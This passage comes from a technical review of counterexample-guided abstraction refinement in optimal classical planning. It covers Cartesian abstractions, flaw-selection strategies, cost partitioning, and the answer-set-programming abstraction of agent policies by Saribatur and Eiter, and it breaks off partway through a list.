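Seipp and Helmert give the example of an operator that changes one variable from 0 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. It leads from abstract state a to abstract state b only if some combination of the other variables' values occurs in both. Checking this can be as hard as testing whether two binary decision diagrams have a solution in common. The best method known takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. With 10⁴ nodes in each, one test can take 10⁸ steps, and refinement can require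 millions of tests.

Merge-and-shrink is more general than Cartesian abstraction, but it cannot store every Cartesian abstraction compactly. Helmert and Röger (2026), in *From Projections to Cartesian Abstractions and Merge-and-Shrink*, proved that each method can need far more space than the other. In one of their examples, the abstraction must distinguish states by whether the sum of n variables, each 0 or 1, is odd. For n = 20, merge-and-shrink needs tables with a total size of 116. A Cartesian abstraction needs more than a million abstract states, because any Cartesian set with more than one state contains two that differ in a single variable, so one has an odd sum and the other an even sum.

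In the reverse example, n variables each take a value from 1 to n. Variable 1 contains the number of the second variable to read, which contains the number of the third. A Cartesian decision tree can choose which variable to read next based on what it has read so far, but merge-and-shrink has to combine the variables in a fixed order. For n = 30, the tree's size is at most 54,930, while merge-and-shrink needs a size of at least 10⁹.

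Although the doubling makes projections awkward for fine-grained refinement, later work has made refinement practical for the simpler classes. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Pattern Selection in Optimal Classical Planning* (Rovner, Sievers and Helmert, 2019) uses the loop to choose collections of pattern databases, and a single run finds an informative collection fairly quickly. *Computing Domain Abstractions for Optimal Classical Planning with Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Kreft, Büchner and colleagues, 2023) uses the loop to compute domain abstractions.

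### The algorithm

Seipp and Helmert's loop works as follows:

1. Put every concrete state into a single abstract state.
2. Find a cheapest path from the abstract initial state to an abstract goal state. If there is none, report that the task has no solution.
3. Apply the path's operators one by one, starting from the concrete initial state. If the run follows the path and ends in a concrete goal state, return the operators as an optimal plan.
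4. Otherwise, stop at the first problem and record it as a flaw.
5. Split the abstract state where the flaw occurred, update the transitions and return to step 2.

The program can also stop at any time, usually because it has reached a time or memory limit, and return the current abstract model.

A flaw is a pair ⟨s, c⟩. Here s is the concrete state where the plan breaks. Write [s] for the abstract state that contains s. Then c is the set of states in [s] from which the plan could have continued. Suppose the next step on the path uses operator o to go from [s] to b. Following the names that Helmert and Röger (2025) use in *E14. Cartesian Abstractions*, a university lecture, there are three kinds of flaw:

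- **Precondition flaw:** o is not applicable in s. The set c contains the states in [s] where it is.
- **Deviation flaw:** o is applicable in s but leads to a state outside b. The set c contains the states in [s] from which o leads into b.
- **Goal flaw:** every operator works, but the final state s is not a goal state. The set c contains the goal states in [s].

Deviation flaws occur because the same operator can lead from one abstract state to several others, depending on the concrete state. In Clarke's terms, s is a dead-end state and the states in c are bad states.

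To repair a flaw, the program picks a variable v whose value in s does not occur in c. It divides the values that [s] allows for v into two groups, one with the value from s and the other with the values from c. This splits [s] into two abstract states, d and e, with s in d and all of c in e. The other variables keep the same allowed values in both.

If a value of v occurs in neither s nor c, Seipp and Helmert put it with s, in d. The rest of the plan might work from e but cannot work from d, so d is probably farther from the goal. Putting more states in d should therefore raise more of the estimated distances. On the ring of eight positions, this rule puts irrelevant positions with the dead end.

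Finally, the program updates the transitions. Only those that start or end in [s] can change. For each one, the program tests whether it still has a witness after d or e takes the place of [s]. Operator o leads from abstract state a to abstract state b if every variable passes these tests:

- If o has a precondition on the variable, a allows the required value.
- If o mentions the variable in its precondition or effect, b allows the value it has afterwards.
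- If o does not mention the variable, a and b have at least one allowed value in common.

If every variable passes, the program could build a witness by choosing a suitable value for each variable separately. A split changes the allowed values of only one variable, so the program then has to test only that variable.

### Why Cartesian sets are enough

For the algorithm to work, c must always be Cartesian, and so must both halves of each split. Seipp and Helmert prove six properties that guarantee this:

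- **P1:** The set of goal states is Cartesian.
- **P2:** For every operator, the set of states where it is applicable is Cartesian.
- **P3:** The intersection of two Cartesian sets is Cartesian.
- **P4:** The regression of a Cartesian set b over an operator o is Cartesian. The regression is the set of all states where o is applicable and leads into b.
- **P5:** If b and c are Cartesian subsets of a Cartesian set a and have no state in common, then a splits into two Cartesian sets, one containing b and the other containing c.
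- **P6:** If c is a Cartesian subset of a Cartesian set a, and s is a state in a but not in c, then a splits into two Cartesian sets, one containing s and the other containing c.

To find c, the program uses P1 for a goal flaw, P2 for a precondition flaw and P4 for a deviation flaw. In each case it then intersects the result with [s], which requires P3. The split uses P6, which follows from P5.

P1 and P2 hold because the goal and the preconditions are lists of atoms, which fix the values of the listed variables and allow any value for the others. P3 holds because we can intersect the allowed values of each variable separately.

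For P4, let Bᵢ be the values that b allows for variable vᵢ. We can work out which values vᵢ may have before o:

- If o does not mention vᵢ, the allowed values are Bᵢ.
- If o leaves vᵢ with a value outside Bᵢ, no value is allowed, and the regression is empty.
- If o has a precondition on vᵢ and leaves vᵢ with a value in Bᵢ, only the value in the precondition is allowed.
- If o has no precondition on vᵢ and sets it to a value in Bᵢ, any value is allowed.

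For example, the regression of {B} × {G} over move-A-B is {A} × {G}, which means the robot must start in room A with the ball already in the gripper.

P5 holds because b and c have no state in common. If they shared an allowed value for every variable, choosing one such value for each variable would give a state that belongs to both sets. So b and c allow entirely different values for at least one variable, and we can split a on that variable. P6 is the case where b contains only s.

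This removes the difficulty that made Clarke's splits NP-hard, because the program only has to separate one state from one Cartesian set, which a single cut can always do.

### Why every split makes progress

A split is useful only if neither half is empty. The half d contains s, so it is not empty. The half e contains c, so we need only show that c is not empty.

For precondition and deviation flaws, the path contains a transition from [s] to b with operator o. This transition has a witness, so some concrete state in [s] allows o and leads into b, and that state belongs to c. For a goal flaw, [s] is an abstract goal state, so it contains at least one concrete goal state, which also belongs to c. The argument would fail if the program kept transitions without a witness, so progress also depends on updating the transitions correctly.

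After the split, no state in d belongs to c, so the same flaw cannot occur again. As in Clarke's loop, a finite model allows only a limited number of splits, so the program must eventually find a plan or prove that none exists.

The individual operations are also fast. The program can store a Cartesian set as k bits, one for each of the task's k atoms, where 1 means that the set allows that value. Intersecting two sets, computing a regression and testing for a transition all take O(k) time, meaning the time grows at most in proportion to k. A task with 20 variables of 10 values each has 10²⁰ states but only 200 atoms.

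To find the abstract state for a given concrete state, the program keeps a binary tree of all its splits. It starts at the top and, at each split, goes left or right depending on the concrete state's value for the split variable. This takes at most k steps, because each step rules out at least one atom. Seipp and Helmert report that their program made tens of thousands of refinements in a few minutes.

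Memory was a bigger problem. In *Efficiently Computing Transitions in Cartesian Abstractions*, Seipp (2024) identifies storing all the abstract transitions as the main bottleneck. His newer algorithm computes them only when the search needs them, so it uses much less memory and solves tasks that could not be solved before.

### The one-ball task from start to finish

For the robot and the ball, the loop needs four splits. The estimate in the table is the cost of the cheapest abstract plan from the initial state:

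| Round | Abstract plan | Estimate | Flaw: s and c | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no operators | 0 | goal: ⟨A, A⟩ and {A, B} × {B} | ball: {A, G} and {B} |
| 2 | drop-in-B | 1 | precondition: ⟨A, A⟩ and {B} × {G} | robot: {A} and {B} |
| 3 | move-A-B, drop-in-B | 2 | precondition: ⟨B, A⟩ and {B} × {G} | ball: {A} and {G}, where robot = B |
| 4 | move-A-B, drop-in-B | 2 | deviation: ⟨A, A⟩ and {A} × {G} | ball: {A} and {G}, where robot = A |
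| 5 | grab-in-A, move-A-B, drop-in-B | 3 | none | none |

At first, the only abstract state contains both the initial state and the goal states, so the empty plan seems to work. After the split on "ball", the abstract states are {A, B} × {A, G} and {A, B} × {B}. The operator drop-in-B leads from the first to the second, because the first contains ⟨B, G⟩.

The plan fails in the real initial state because the robot is in the wrong room and the ball is not in the gripper. The program could split on either variable, and in this example it splits on "robot". Now move-A-B leads from {A} × {A, G} to {B} × {A, G}, and drop-in-B is possible only from the second state.

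In round 3, the robot moves to room B without the ball, so it cannot drop the ball there. The program splits {B} × {A, G} into {B} × {A} and {B} × {G}.

This does not raise the estimate. The abstract initial state {A} × {A, G} still includes ⟨A, G⟩, from which move-A-B leads to {B} × {G}. The search therefore returns the same two operators, but the path now goes through {B} × {G} while the real robot ends up in {B} × {A}, which is a deviation flaw. Regressing {B} × {G} over move-A-B gives {A} × {G}, and the program separates this set from ⟨A, A⟩. The next plan includes grab-in-A and works.

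The final model has five abstract states, compared with six concrete ones, because only the two goal states are still grouped together. A task this small has few states to merge, but the choice of split in round 2 also affects the result. If the program splits on "ball" instead, it needs only three splits and ends with four abstract states, {A, B} × {A}, {A} × {G}, {B} × {G} and {A, B} × {B}, whose estimates are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The robot's location does not matter while the ball is in room A, because the only way to pick the ball up there leaves the robot in room A. Seipp and Helmert's default rule would choose this split, because it selects the variable that has already lost the largest share of its values.

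### Why stopping early is still useful

On a large task, the loop may run out of time before it finds a plan. The unfinished abstraction can still guide an ordinary search of the concrete model. For each concrete state s, let h(s) be the cost of the cheapest abstract path from [s] to a goal state, or infinity if no such path exists. The function h is a heuristic, which means that it estimates the cost of reaching the goal from s.

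A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates:

*h(s) ≤ h\*(s) for every state s,*

where h\*(s) is the true cost of the cheapest plan from s. Every abstraction that the loop produces gives an admissible heuristic. Because the abstract model keeps every concrete run, it contains a path that matches the cheapest concrete plan from s and has the same cost. The cheapest abstract path can only cost the same or less.

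For example, if the program stops after two splits of the one-ball task, it has three abstract states. It estimates 2 for ⟨A, A⟩ and 1 for ⟨B, A⟩, but the true costs are 3 and 4. Its estimates of 2 for ⟨A, G⟩ and 1 for ⟨B, G⟩ are correct. Further refinement can raise an estimate but never lower it, because every path in the refined model also exists in the coarser one.

Seipp and Helmert use these estimates in A\*, a search algorithm that first explores the states with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A\* finds an optimal plan if one exists. Higher estimates usually reduce the number of states it explores.

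However, each improvement tends to require adding more abstract states than the last. Richard Korf conjectured that the highest estimate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of abstract states, so raising it by 1 might require doubling that number. Seipp and Helmert therefore also build several smaller abstractions and add up their estimates.

Simply adding the estimates from several abstractions could give too high a total. In an example from Helmert and Röger's lecture, a truck must take two packages from left to right. The optimal plan costs 5: load both packages, drive, and unload both. An abstraction that follows only the truck and one package gives an estimate of 3. A second abstraction for the other package would also give 3, and the total of 6 would be too high because both estimates include the drive.

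The remedy is to divide each operator's cost between the abstractions. In Seipp and Helmert's method, saturated cost partitioning, the first abstraction keeps only as much of the cost as it needs to preserve its estimates. For an operator o, this is the largest value of

*h(a) − h(b)*

over all abstract transitions from a to b with operator o, where the goal is reachable from b. The next abstraction gets whatever is left. With the truck, the first abstraction uses up the whole cost of driving. For the second, driving is free, and loading and unloading the other package cost 1 each, so it gives an estimate of 2. The total is 5, which is exactly right.

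### Numbers without a limit

The guarantee that the loop will finish requires a finite number of states. *Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Simple Numeric Planning* (Schindler, Speck and Helmert, 2026) extends the algorithm to variables that can be any integer. Operators can set such a variable to a constant or add a constant to it, and an abstract state allows one interval of values for each variable.

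In one example, x starts at 0 and the goal is x ≥ 6. One operator adds 1 if x is at least 4, and another adds 4 if x is 0. The loop first separates values up to 5 from values of 6 or more. A precondition flaw then makes it split off the interval from 4 to 5, and a deviation flaw makes it separate 4 from 5. The next plan adds 4 once and then adds 1 twice, which reaches the goal.

If a plan exists and every operator has a positive integer cost, the loop always finds an optimal plan. Only finitely many operator sequences cost no more than the optimal plan. Each sequence can fail in only finitely many concrete states, and each of those states can cause only finitely many splits, because every split moves a limit of its interval closer to the state's value.

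If there is no plan, the loop may run forever. Suppose x starts at 0, the goal is x = 5, and the operators add 2 or subtract 2. No plan exists because x stays even. But any finite division of the integers into intervals includes one with no upper limit, which contains both even and odd numbers. An abstract run can enter that interval at an even number, leave it at an odd one and go down to 5, so the search always finds another spurious plan. On the ring, a Cartesian set could list just the positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, but a single interval cannot leave out the odd numbers in between.

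## Which flaw should be repaired first, and how much does it matter?

When an abstract plan fails, the program usually has more than one way to repair the model. Each round of Cartesian refinement involves up to four choices:

- which abstract plan to test, if several share the lowest cost
- which flaw to repair, if the plan breaks in more than one place
- which variable to split
- which half of the split gets the leftover values, meaning those that play no part in the flaw

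These choices affect how many splits the loop needs and how good its estimates are if it runs out of time, but they cannot make the final answer wrong.

Seipp and Helmert kept the first two choices simple. Their program tests an arbitrary cheapest plan and repairs the first flaw it meets. To choose the variable, they use a rule called max-refined. Among the variables that can separate s from c, it picks the one with the lowest value of

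*(number of values that [s] still allows) / (number of values in the domain).*

If [s] allows 4 of one variable's 10 values and 2 of another's 3, the ratios are 0.4 and 0.67, so the program splits the first variable. The reason for this rule is that, in preliminary experiments, it clearly beat both a random choice and the opposite rule, which picks the least refined variable.

Later tests support choosing the most refined split. In *New Flaw Search Strategies in CEGAR for Cartesian Abstractions*, Pozo, Torralba and Linares López (2026) compared rules for choosing among all the flaws they found along a plan. Working forwards, the loop solved 159 of 1,260 tasks with the most refined split, 97 with the least refined and an average of 104 with random splits. They suggest that choosing the most refined split helps because it focuses the loop on states it has already refined.

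### Following every cheapest plan at once

Testing an arbitrary plan can waste many splits. *New Refinement Strategies for Cartesian Abstractions* (Speck and Seipp, 2022) gives an example with a start state, a goal state and middle states numbered from 0 to n. The agent can go from the start to any middle state in one step, but only middle state 0 has a step to the goal.

After the first split, the abstract model has three states: the start, all the middle states together, and the goal. It has n + 1 optimal plans, and only the one through state 0 works. A program that tests one plan at a time may split off the n wrong middle states one by one and end with n + 3 abstract states, while one that tests all the plans finishes with three.

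How bad this gets depends on where the split puts the leftover values. Suppose the first plan fails at middle state 5. The split must separate 5 from 0, but the other middle states can go with either. If they stay with 0, the next plan can fail at one of them in the same way. If they go with 5, as in Seipp and Helmert's rule, 0 is alone after one split and the next plan works.

Speck and Seipp test all optimal abstract plans by running a depth-first search in the concrete model. The search starts from the initial state and follows only operators that belong to some optimal abstract plan. If an operator is not applicable or leads to the wrong abstract state, the search records a flaw and tries the next operator. It ends with either a working plan or a complete list of flaws.

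The program can then repair the flaw with the lowest estimated distance to the goal. It can also choose the split that removes the most flaws from an abstract state, a rule called "cover". But listing all the flaws takes time, so a third method, "batch", repairs many of them before searching again, in order of increasing estimate. If an earlier repair has raised a flaw's estimate, the program skips that flaw, because it no longer lies on an optimal plan.

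Speck and Seipp compared these methods on 1,827 tasks from planning competitions. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, with at most 15 minutes for refinement. If refinement did not find a plan, A\* searched the concrete model with the resulting estimates:

| Plans tested | Flaws repaired per round | Choice of split | Solved by refinement alone | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | the first | max-refined | 499 | 802 |
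| all | one, farthest from the goal | max-refined | 345 | 780 |
| all | one, nearest the goal | max-refined | 382 | 792 |
| all | one, nearest the goal | cover | 393 | 797 |
| all | a batch, nearest first | cover | 534 | 812 |

Repairing flaws near the goal worked better than repairing distant ones, but only the batch method made up for the time spent listing the flaws. It often needed less than a tenth as many splits as the older method, but it solved only 7% more tasks by refinement and about 1% more in total.

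### Working backwards from the goal

Pozo and colleagues look for flaws near the goal differently, by checking the plan backwards. In their example, a truck starts on the right and must bring two packages, p and q, from left to right. The abstract model leaves out the truck's location and, once q has arrived, treats p being in the truck the same as p being on the right. The optimal abstract plan is to pick up q, pick up p and drop q on the right.

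A forward check fails at once because the truck is not on the left, so the program splits the first abstract state by the truck's position.

A backward check starts from the goal, with both packages on the right. Before the last operator, q must be in the truck and p must already be on the right. But the abstract state at that point has p in the truck, so no concrete state satisfies both conditions. The program therefore splits the last abstract state by whether p is in the truck or on the right.

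The plan has another flaw in the middle, where the truck picks up p on the left and then drops q on the right without driving. The program finds flaws like this by continuing after the first failure as if the operator had worked.

A forward repair also groups the leftover values with s, while a backward repair groups them with the states that the previous operator can reach. Both rules put the leftover values in the half that is probably farther from the goal, which tends to raise more estimates.

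Pozo and colleagues used 42 planning domains with 30 tasks each, and allowed 30 minutes and 8 GB per task. With one abstraction, the results were:

| Flaw repaired | Solved by refinement alone | Solved with A\* |
|---|---|---|
| first forward flaw | 173 | 416 |
| first backward flaw | 133 | 451 |

With A\*, the backward version solved every task the forward version solved, plus 35 more, but it was clearly worse at finding plans by refinement alone.

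The difference comes from which states are split. In about 99% of cases, the backward flaw was closer to the goal than the forward flaw. Many optimal paths pass through states near the goal, so a split there can raise the estimates of many other states. Forward repairs mainly improve the estimate for the initial state and help the refinement loop find a real plan from there.

On a transport task with an optimal cost of 815, using 50,000 abstract states, the estimate for the initial state was 685 with forward repairs and 637 with backward repairs. But the average estimate over all concrete states was 134 with forward repairs and 221 with backward repairs. A\* uses estimates for many states, and it took 2.12 seconds with the forward version and 0.66 seconds with the backward one. On a logistics task where A\* had to explore only a few states, the forward version was faster.

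With A\*, even choosing at random among the backward flaws solved 443 tasks on average, about as many as the best forward rule (442). The best backward rule, which used potentials, solved 461. Potentials are numbers that a linear program assigns to atoms to estimate the distance to the goal. No rule was always best, and choosing the best of 13 rules and three search directions for each task in hindsight would have solved 513.

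### Adding estimates from several abstractions

Even with better splits, refining a single abstraction brings diminishing returns, so it still helps to add the estimates of several small abstractions, using saturated cost partitioning to keep the total from being too high.

Suppose a company must deliver a parcel and a letter. A van delivers both for 5, a bike delivers only the parcel for 3, and the post delivers only the letter for 4. An abstraction that follows only the parcel gives an estimate of 3, and one that follows only the letter gives 4. Their sum is 7, which is too high because the cheapest plan, using the van, costs 5.

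If the parcel's abstraction comes first, it takes its share of each cost and leaves the rest for the letter:

| Operator | Full cost | Used for the parcel | Left for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| van | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| bike | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| post | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The parcel needs only 3 of the van's cost, because the bike could deliver it for 3. With the remaining costs, the cheapest way to deliver the letter is by van, for 2. The total is 3 + 2 = 5, which is correct.

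The total is never too high, because the shares of each operator's cost add up to no more than its full cost. A real plan's costs in the separate abstractions therefore add up to no more than its true cost, and each abstraction's estimate is no higher than the plan's cost in that abstraction.

The order of the abstractions can change the estimate. If the letter comes first, it uses 4 of the van's cost and leaves 1 for the parcel, so the total is again 5. But once the parcel has arrived and only the letter remains, the true cost is 4, and the parcel-first order gives 2 while the letter-first order gives 4. If only the parcel remains, the true cost is 3, and the parcel-first order gives 3 while the letter-first order gives 1. A program can compute both totals and use the higher one, which always equals the true cost in this example.

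### What several abstractions achieved

Seipp and Helmert tested their method on 1,667 competition tasks, with 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory for each. Refinement could take up to 15 minutes. With one abstraction, the method solved 682 tasks. It also solved 682 when the same time was divided between ten abstractions of the same task, but only 515 with 1,000 abstractions. Seipp and Helmert suspect the abstractions were too similar.

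One remedy is to give each abstraction its own goal. That goal can be one of the original goal atoms or a landmark, an atom that must become true at some point in every plan. In the one-ball task, "ball = G" is a landmark because the robot has to pick up the ball.

A landmark doesn't have to stay true, so the estimate must not add anything for reaching it again. The program therefore treats any state that might come after the landmark as a goal state.

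Landmarks can also cause repeated work. If x must go from 0 to 1 and then to 2, the abstraction for x = 2 includes the step from 0 to 1, which the abstraction for x = 1 already covers. An improved version merges the values 0 and 1 when the goal is x = 2.

| Heuristic | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| one Cartesian abstraction | 682 |
| one abstraction per goal atom | 744 |
| one per landmark | 749 |
| one per landmark, with earlier landmarks merged | 779 |
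| the improved landmark version, plus goal atoms if time remains | 790 |
| post-hoc optimization | 737 |
| merge-and-shrink | 752 |
| iPDB | 860 |

The last three rows are competing methods. Post-hoc optimization is another way to combine estimates, here from projections onto one or two variables. The strongest of these methods, iPDB, spends up to 15 minutes searching for a good collection of pattern databases.

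The figure of 790 may be slightly high by chance, since the program considers the abstractions in a random order. Ten preliminary runs averaged 783 solved tasks, with a standard deviation of 4. Even that average is about 100 more than one abstraction solved, a much larger gain than Speck and Seipp later got from better flaw selection. Seipp and Helmert report that using the highest total from several orders solved more tasks than iPDB.

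### How much the choice matters now

The choice of flaw makes less difference when a planner combines many abstractions. Pozo and colleagues tested this on the same 1,260 tasks:

| Setting | First forward flaw | First backward flaw | Best rule tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| one abstraction with A\* | 416 | 451 | 461 |
| several abstractions with A\* | 484 | 496 | 500 |
| Scorpion | 727 | 739 | 749 |

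Scorpion is a leading optimal planner that combines Cartesian abstractions with pattern databases and other techniques. Its best result came from choosing the most refined split among all the backward flaws. With a single abstraction, the best rule solved about 11% more tasks than the original rule, but in the other two settings it solved only 3% more. One reason for the smaller gain is that later abstractions have little cost left, so few splits can raise their estimates. The comparison does not include Speck and Seipp's batch method.

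The choice of split has wider effects in domain abstractions, such as those that Kreft and colleagues compute, because separating two values of a variable divides every abstract state that contains both. Suppose the truck task has 100 extra locations that no useful plan visits. A domain abstraction can merge them with the left or right side, but it must then either ignore the truck's position throughout the state space or separate left from right throughout, which gives 18 abstract states. Pozo and colleagues' Cartesian abstraction separates left from right in only some parts of the state space and has eight abstract states.

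### From planning tasks to policy failures

All these experiments measure planning speed by counting the tasks a program can solve optimally within a limit. But when we look for a policy failure, we usually don't need an optimal one.

The results for refinement alone are the closest match to policy checking, because there the loop itself has to find a real plan. Repairing the first forward flaw solved 173 tasks, compared with 133 for the first backward flaw, so the better choice for A\* may be the worse one for checking a policy. However, Pozo and colleagues point out that planning research concentrates on tasks that have a solution, while model checkers mainly try to prove that no error is reachable. The number of solved tasks is therefore weak evidence of how quickly each rule would prove a policy safe.

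The planning tasks also have one known initial state and many possible actions, each with one outcome. If a policy chooses one action in each state, it has only one run, which we can simply execute. The search becomes difficult when there are many possible initial states or when outcomes are uncertain.

Finally, a policy can make the operators much more complicated. Cartesian refinement requires the set of states where an operator is applicable to be Cartesian. Suppose a policy moves east only when x < y, and both variables range from 1 to 10. The states that satisfy x < y do not form a Cartesian set. Expressing this rule with ordinary preconditions would take 45 copies of the operator, one for each pair of values where x < y. A neural network's choices may have no simple pattern, and could require a separate copy for almost every state.

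## How is a rule-based policy abstracted, and what is repaired when its failure cannot be reproduced?

In answer set programming (ASP), the policy "move east when x < y" needs one rule instead of 45 copies of an operator. Saribatur and Eiter use ASP to write an agent's surroundings, actions and policy as a single logic program, then simplify the program and search the simpler version for a failure.

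### Writing a policy as rules

An answer set program is a list of rules of the form "head ← body", where the head is true whenever everything in the body is true. "Not p" counts as true if no rule derives p. A rule without a head is a constraint, which forbids any situation where its body is true. An answer set is a set of facts that satisfies all the rules and contains only facts that the rules derive. A program can have one answer set, several or none. To find them, a solver first grounds the program, replacing the variables in each rule with every suitable combination of constants, and then searches. Grounding still produces the 45 cases of "x < y", but nobody has to write them out, and a simplification can work on the short rules with variables.

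If the facts include a time T, an answer set can describe a run. For the robot that looks for a missing person, one of the action rules is:

```
robotAt(X, Y, T+1) ← goTo(X, Y, T)
```

If the robot goes to cell (X, Y) at time T, it is there at time T+1. One of the policy rules is:

```
goTo(X, Y, T) ← seen(T), not caught(T), personAt(X, Y, T)
```

Once the robot has seen the person, one rule sends it to the person's cell. Until then, another rule makes it choose exactly one of the farthest cells. Further rules determine what the robot can see, which cells are farthest and whether it has caught the person. No action changes these facts directly, but they can change whenever the robot moves.

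We can look for a failure by adding a constraint that forbids catching the person. Any remaining answer set describes a run in which the robot has not caught the person by the last time step.

Let P(s) be the set of plans that the policy accepts in state s. Each plan has a subgoal, such as reaching a farthest cell. After finishing a plan, the agent picks another from the set for its new state. The policy works if every such run reaches the goal.

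### Merging states and actions

Saribatur and Eiter define the abstract system with two maps, one that merges states and one that merges plans into abstract actions. For the missing-person search, they divide the n × n grid into four regions (nw, ne, sw and se). The robot's position becomes a region, and "go to cell (X, Y)" becomes "go to the region that contains (X, Y)".

Abstract state x has a transition to abstract state y under abstract action a if

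*there are a state s in x, a plan σ in a and a state t in y such that σ ∈ P(s) and σ can lead from s to t.*

This is existential abstraction with one extra condition, σ ∈ P(s), which excludes actions the agent could take but the policy would not choose. The abstract system therefore over-approximates the policy's behaviour.

A whole plan counts as one transition, so the model omits the states in the middle of the plan. This is fine for a goal that the agent only has to satisfy at the end of a plan. A search for unsafe states would need a separate transition for each step, because the agent could enter an unsafe state partway through a plan.

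### Simplifying the program without losing a failure

Building the abstract system directly from its definition would require going through the concrete transitions, which abstraction is supposed to avoid. Saribatur and Eiter therefore rewrite the program one rule at a time. They can omit some kinds of fact, which they call literal omission, or merge constants, such as the numbers of neighbouring rows, into one.

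A careless rewrite can delete the very failure we are looking for. Saribatur and Eiter (2020), in *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs*, illustrate the danger with a program of four rules. With words in place of their letters, it is:

```
left ← not right
right ← not left
arrives ← left, not blocked
blocked ← right
```

The robot turns left and arrives, or it turns right and gets stuck. The two answer sets are {left, arrives} and {right, blocked}.

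Suppose we omit "right" and "blocked". If we simply delete them from the rules, we get:

```
left
arrives ← left
```

The only answer set is now {left, arrives}, so the robot seems to arrive every time. The mistake is that "left" used to depend on a condition that the program can no longer check. To be safe, a rule that loses part of its body must become optional. ASP has choice rules for this purpose, which put the head in braces:

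```
{left}
{arrives} ← left
```

This program's answer sets are {left, arrives}, {left} and the empty set. The real failure {right, blocked} becomes the empty set after the omission. The answer set {left} is spurious, because the real robot always arrives after turning left.

If a constraint mentions an omitted fact, the rewrite drops the whole constraint, because removing only the fact could rule out genuine answer sets. For example, the constraint "← left, blocked" has no effect on the original program, because the robot is never blocked after turning left. Shortening it to "← left" would rule out the genuine answer set {left, arrives}.

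Merging constants causes similar uncertainty. In the original program, the robot catches the person when both are in the same cell. After the merge, the program represents only that they are in the same region, so "caught" becomes optional.

A rule with a negated condition needs an additional rule when it is abstracted. Suppose a policy lets the robot enter any cell that is not blocked, and we merge a free cell 4 with a blocked cell 5. The merged cell counts as blocked because cell 5 is, so the rule no longer allows the robot to enter, although the real robot can enter cell 4. The rewrite adds a second rule that makes entering optional when a merged cell counts as blocked. A rule with several negated conditions may need an extra rule for every combination of them. Saribatur, Eiter and Schüller (2021) point out in *Abstraction for non-ground answer set programs* that the abstract program can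 therefore be exponentially longer than the original, although most practical rules contain few negations.

Making the heads of policy rules optional is safe but unhelpful. If "goTo" is optional, the abstract robot can stand still forever, and the search returns that as a failure. Saribatur and Eiter avoid this where they can by keeping the facts that trigger the policy exact. In the missing-person program, "seen" and "caught" take only time as an argument, and the abstraction never merges times, so both facts stay exact and the robot still has to move.

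### The missing-person search, simplified

The first abstraction keeps only the regions of the robot and the person, and whether the robot has seen or caught the person. It omits the obstacles and the rules about the farthest cell. The abstract robot behaves as follows:

- If it has not seen the person, it goes to any one of the four regions.
- If it has seen but not caught the person, it goes to the person's region.
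- At any time, it may or may not see the person.
- If it is in the person's region, it may or may not catch the person.

The abstraction has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states in which the robot has not caught the person, regardless of grid size.

The search returns a counterexample in which the robot starts in nw and makes three moves, first within nw, then to ne, and then within ne. Since the last move begins and ends in ne, the abstract robot could repeat it forever.

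Saribatur and Eiter then try to reproduce the run on a real grid. The first two moves work. At time 2, the robot is in ne and should go to another cell in ne, but the policy sends it back to nw. They find no concrete run that follows all three moves, so the counterexample is spurious.

The abstract robot could stay in ne because the abstraction had dropped the instruction to go to the *farthest* cell. Saribatur and Eiter eliminate this counterexample by adding the instruction back in a coarse form. For each region, the program now records which region may contain the farthest cell and whether the distance to it is less than n/2 or at least n/2. On an 8 × 8 grid, this divides distances into those below 4 and those of 4 or more.

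Unlike a Cartesian refinement, this repair can split every abstract state at once.

### Two ways for a counterexample to break

Suppose a real run has followed the counterexample as far as state s, and the next step uses abstract action a to reach abstract state y. Saribatur and Eiter give two reasons why the run may be unable to continue:

- **The policy selects no matching plan.** P(s) contains no plan that belongs to a.
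- **The plan leads somewhere else.** P(s) contains a plan that belongs to a, but it cannot lead from s to any state in y.

These resemble the precondition and deviation flaws in Cartesian refinement, except that the policy as well as the world can block an action. The robot in ne could have moved to another cell in ne, but its policy did not select that move.

The reason a counterexample cannot be reproduced suggests which detail the abstraction is missing. If the policy selects no matching plan, the abstraction has merged states that the policy treats differently, so the repair should restore something the policy depends on, such as the distance. If the plan leads somewhere else, the repair should restore something that affects the result of the action. For example, the policy might send the robot to ne as expected, but the robot might see the person on arrival, although the counterexample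 requires that it does not. The missing detail would then be the obstacles on the robot's line of sight.

Saribatur and Eiter suggest looking for violated constraints to find the missing detail. One might be that the robot can't travel a shorter distance than before. They also note that a systematic method becomes necessary when the policy depends on facts that no action changes, such as the obstacle layout.

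### What "never reaches the goal" requires

If the abstract search finds no failure, we want to conclude that the policy works. Saribatur and Eiter state two conditions for this.

The first is that every state has a successor under the policy. Suppose an abstract state contains two concrete states. In one, the policy leads straight to the goal, and in the other, it selects no plan, so the agent is stuck. The abstract state has a transition to the goal because one of its members does. The stuck state adds no transition, so the search finds only runs that succeed. An over-approximation keeps every step that can happen but does not record which states have no next step. One remedy is to give each stuck state a transition to itself. The abstract state then also gets a transition to itself, and the search can find a run that stays there forever.

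The second condition is that goal states remain distinguishable from other states. The abstract missing-person program meets this condition by keeping "caught" as a separate fact. This allows a new kind of false alarm, in which the abstract robot stays in the right region but never catches a person whom the real robot would have caught.

The search must also allow enough time steps for a run to repeat a state, because every endless run in a finite model eventually does. The abstract model has 32 non-goal states, so any run of 33 states that never reaches the goal must repeat one, and a limit of 33 states is enough. With a lower limit, a search that finds no failure does not rule out failures in longer runs.

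### The first results

The 2018 paper describes its policy results as preliminary, including the direct search that failed at n = 64, and gives no running times for them. It also has no automatic way to remove spurious candidates; Saribatur and Eiter chose the distance information themselves.

They also tried a related puzzle, which asks for a path through a grid that never returns to a cell. At n = 10, the direct approach found no solution in five hours. Starting with an abstraction and refining it by hand was faster. This suggests the loop can help on grid problems, but leaves open whether a program could choose the refinements.

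### Finding the missing detail with a debugger

Saribatur and Eiter's work on omission uses debugging to decide which facts to restore. Saribatur and colleagues developed a similar method for merged constants. Given an abstract answer set, it works as follows:

1. Add constraints to the original program so that it accepts only answer sets that match the abstract one. Every abstract fact must have at least one true concrete counterpart, and no other concrete facts of those kinds may be true.
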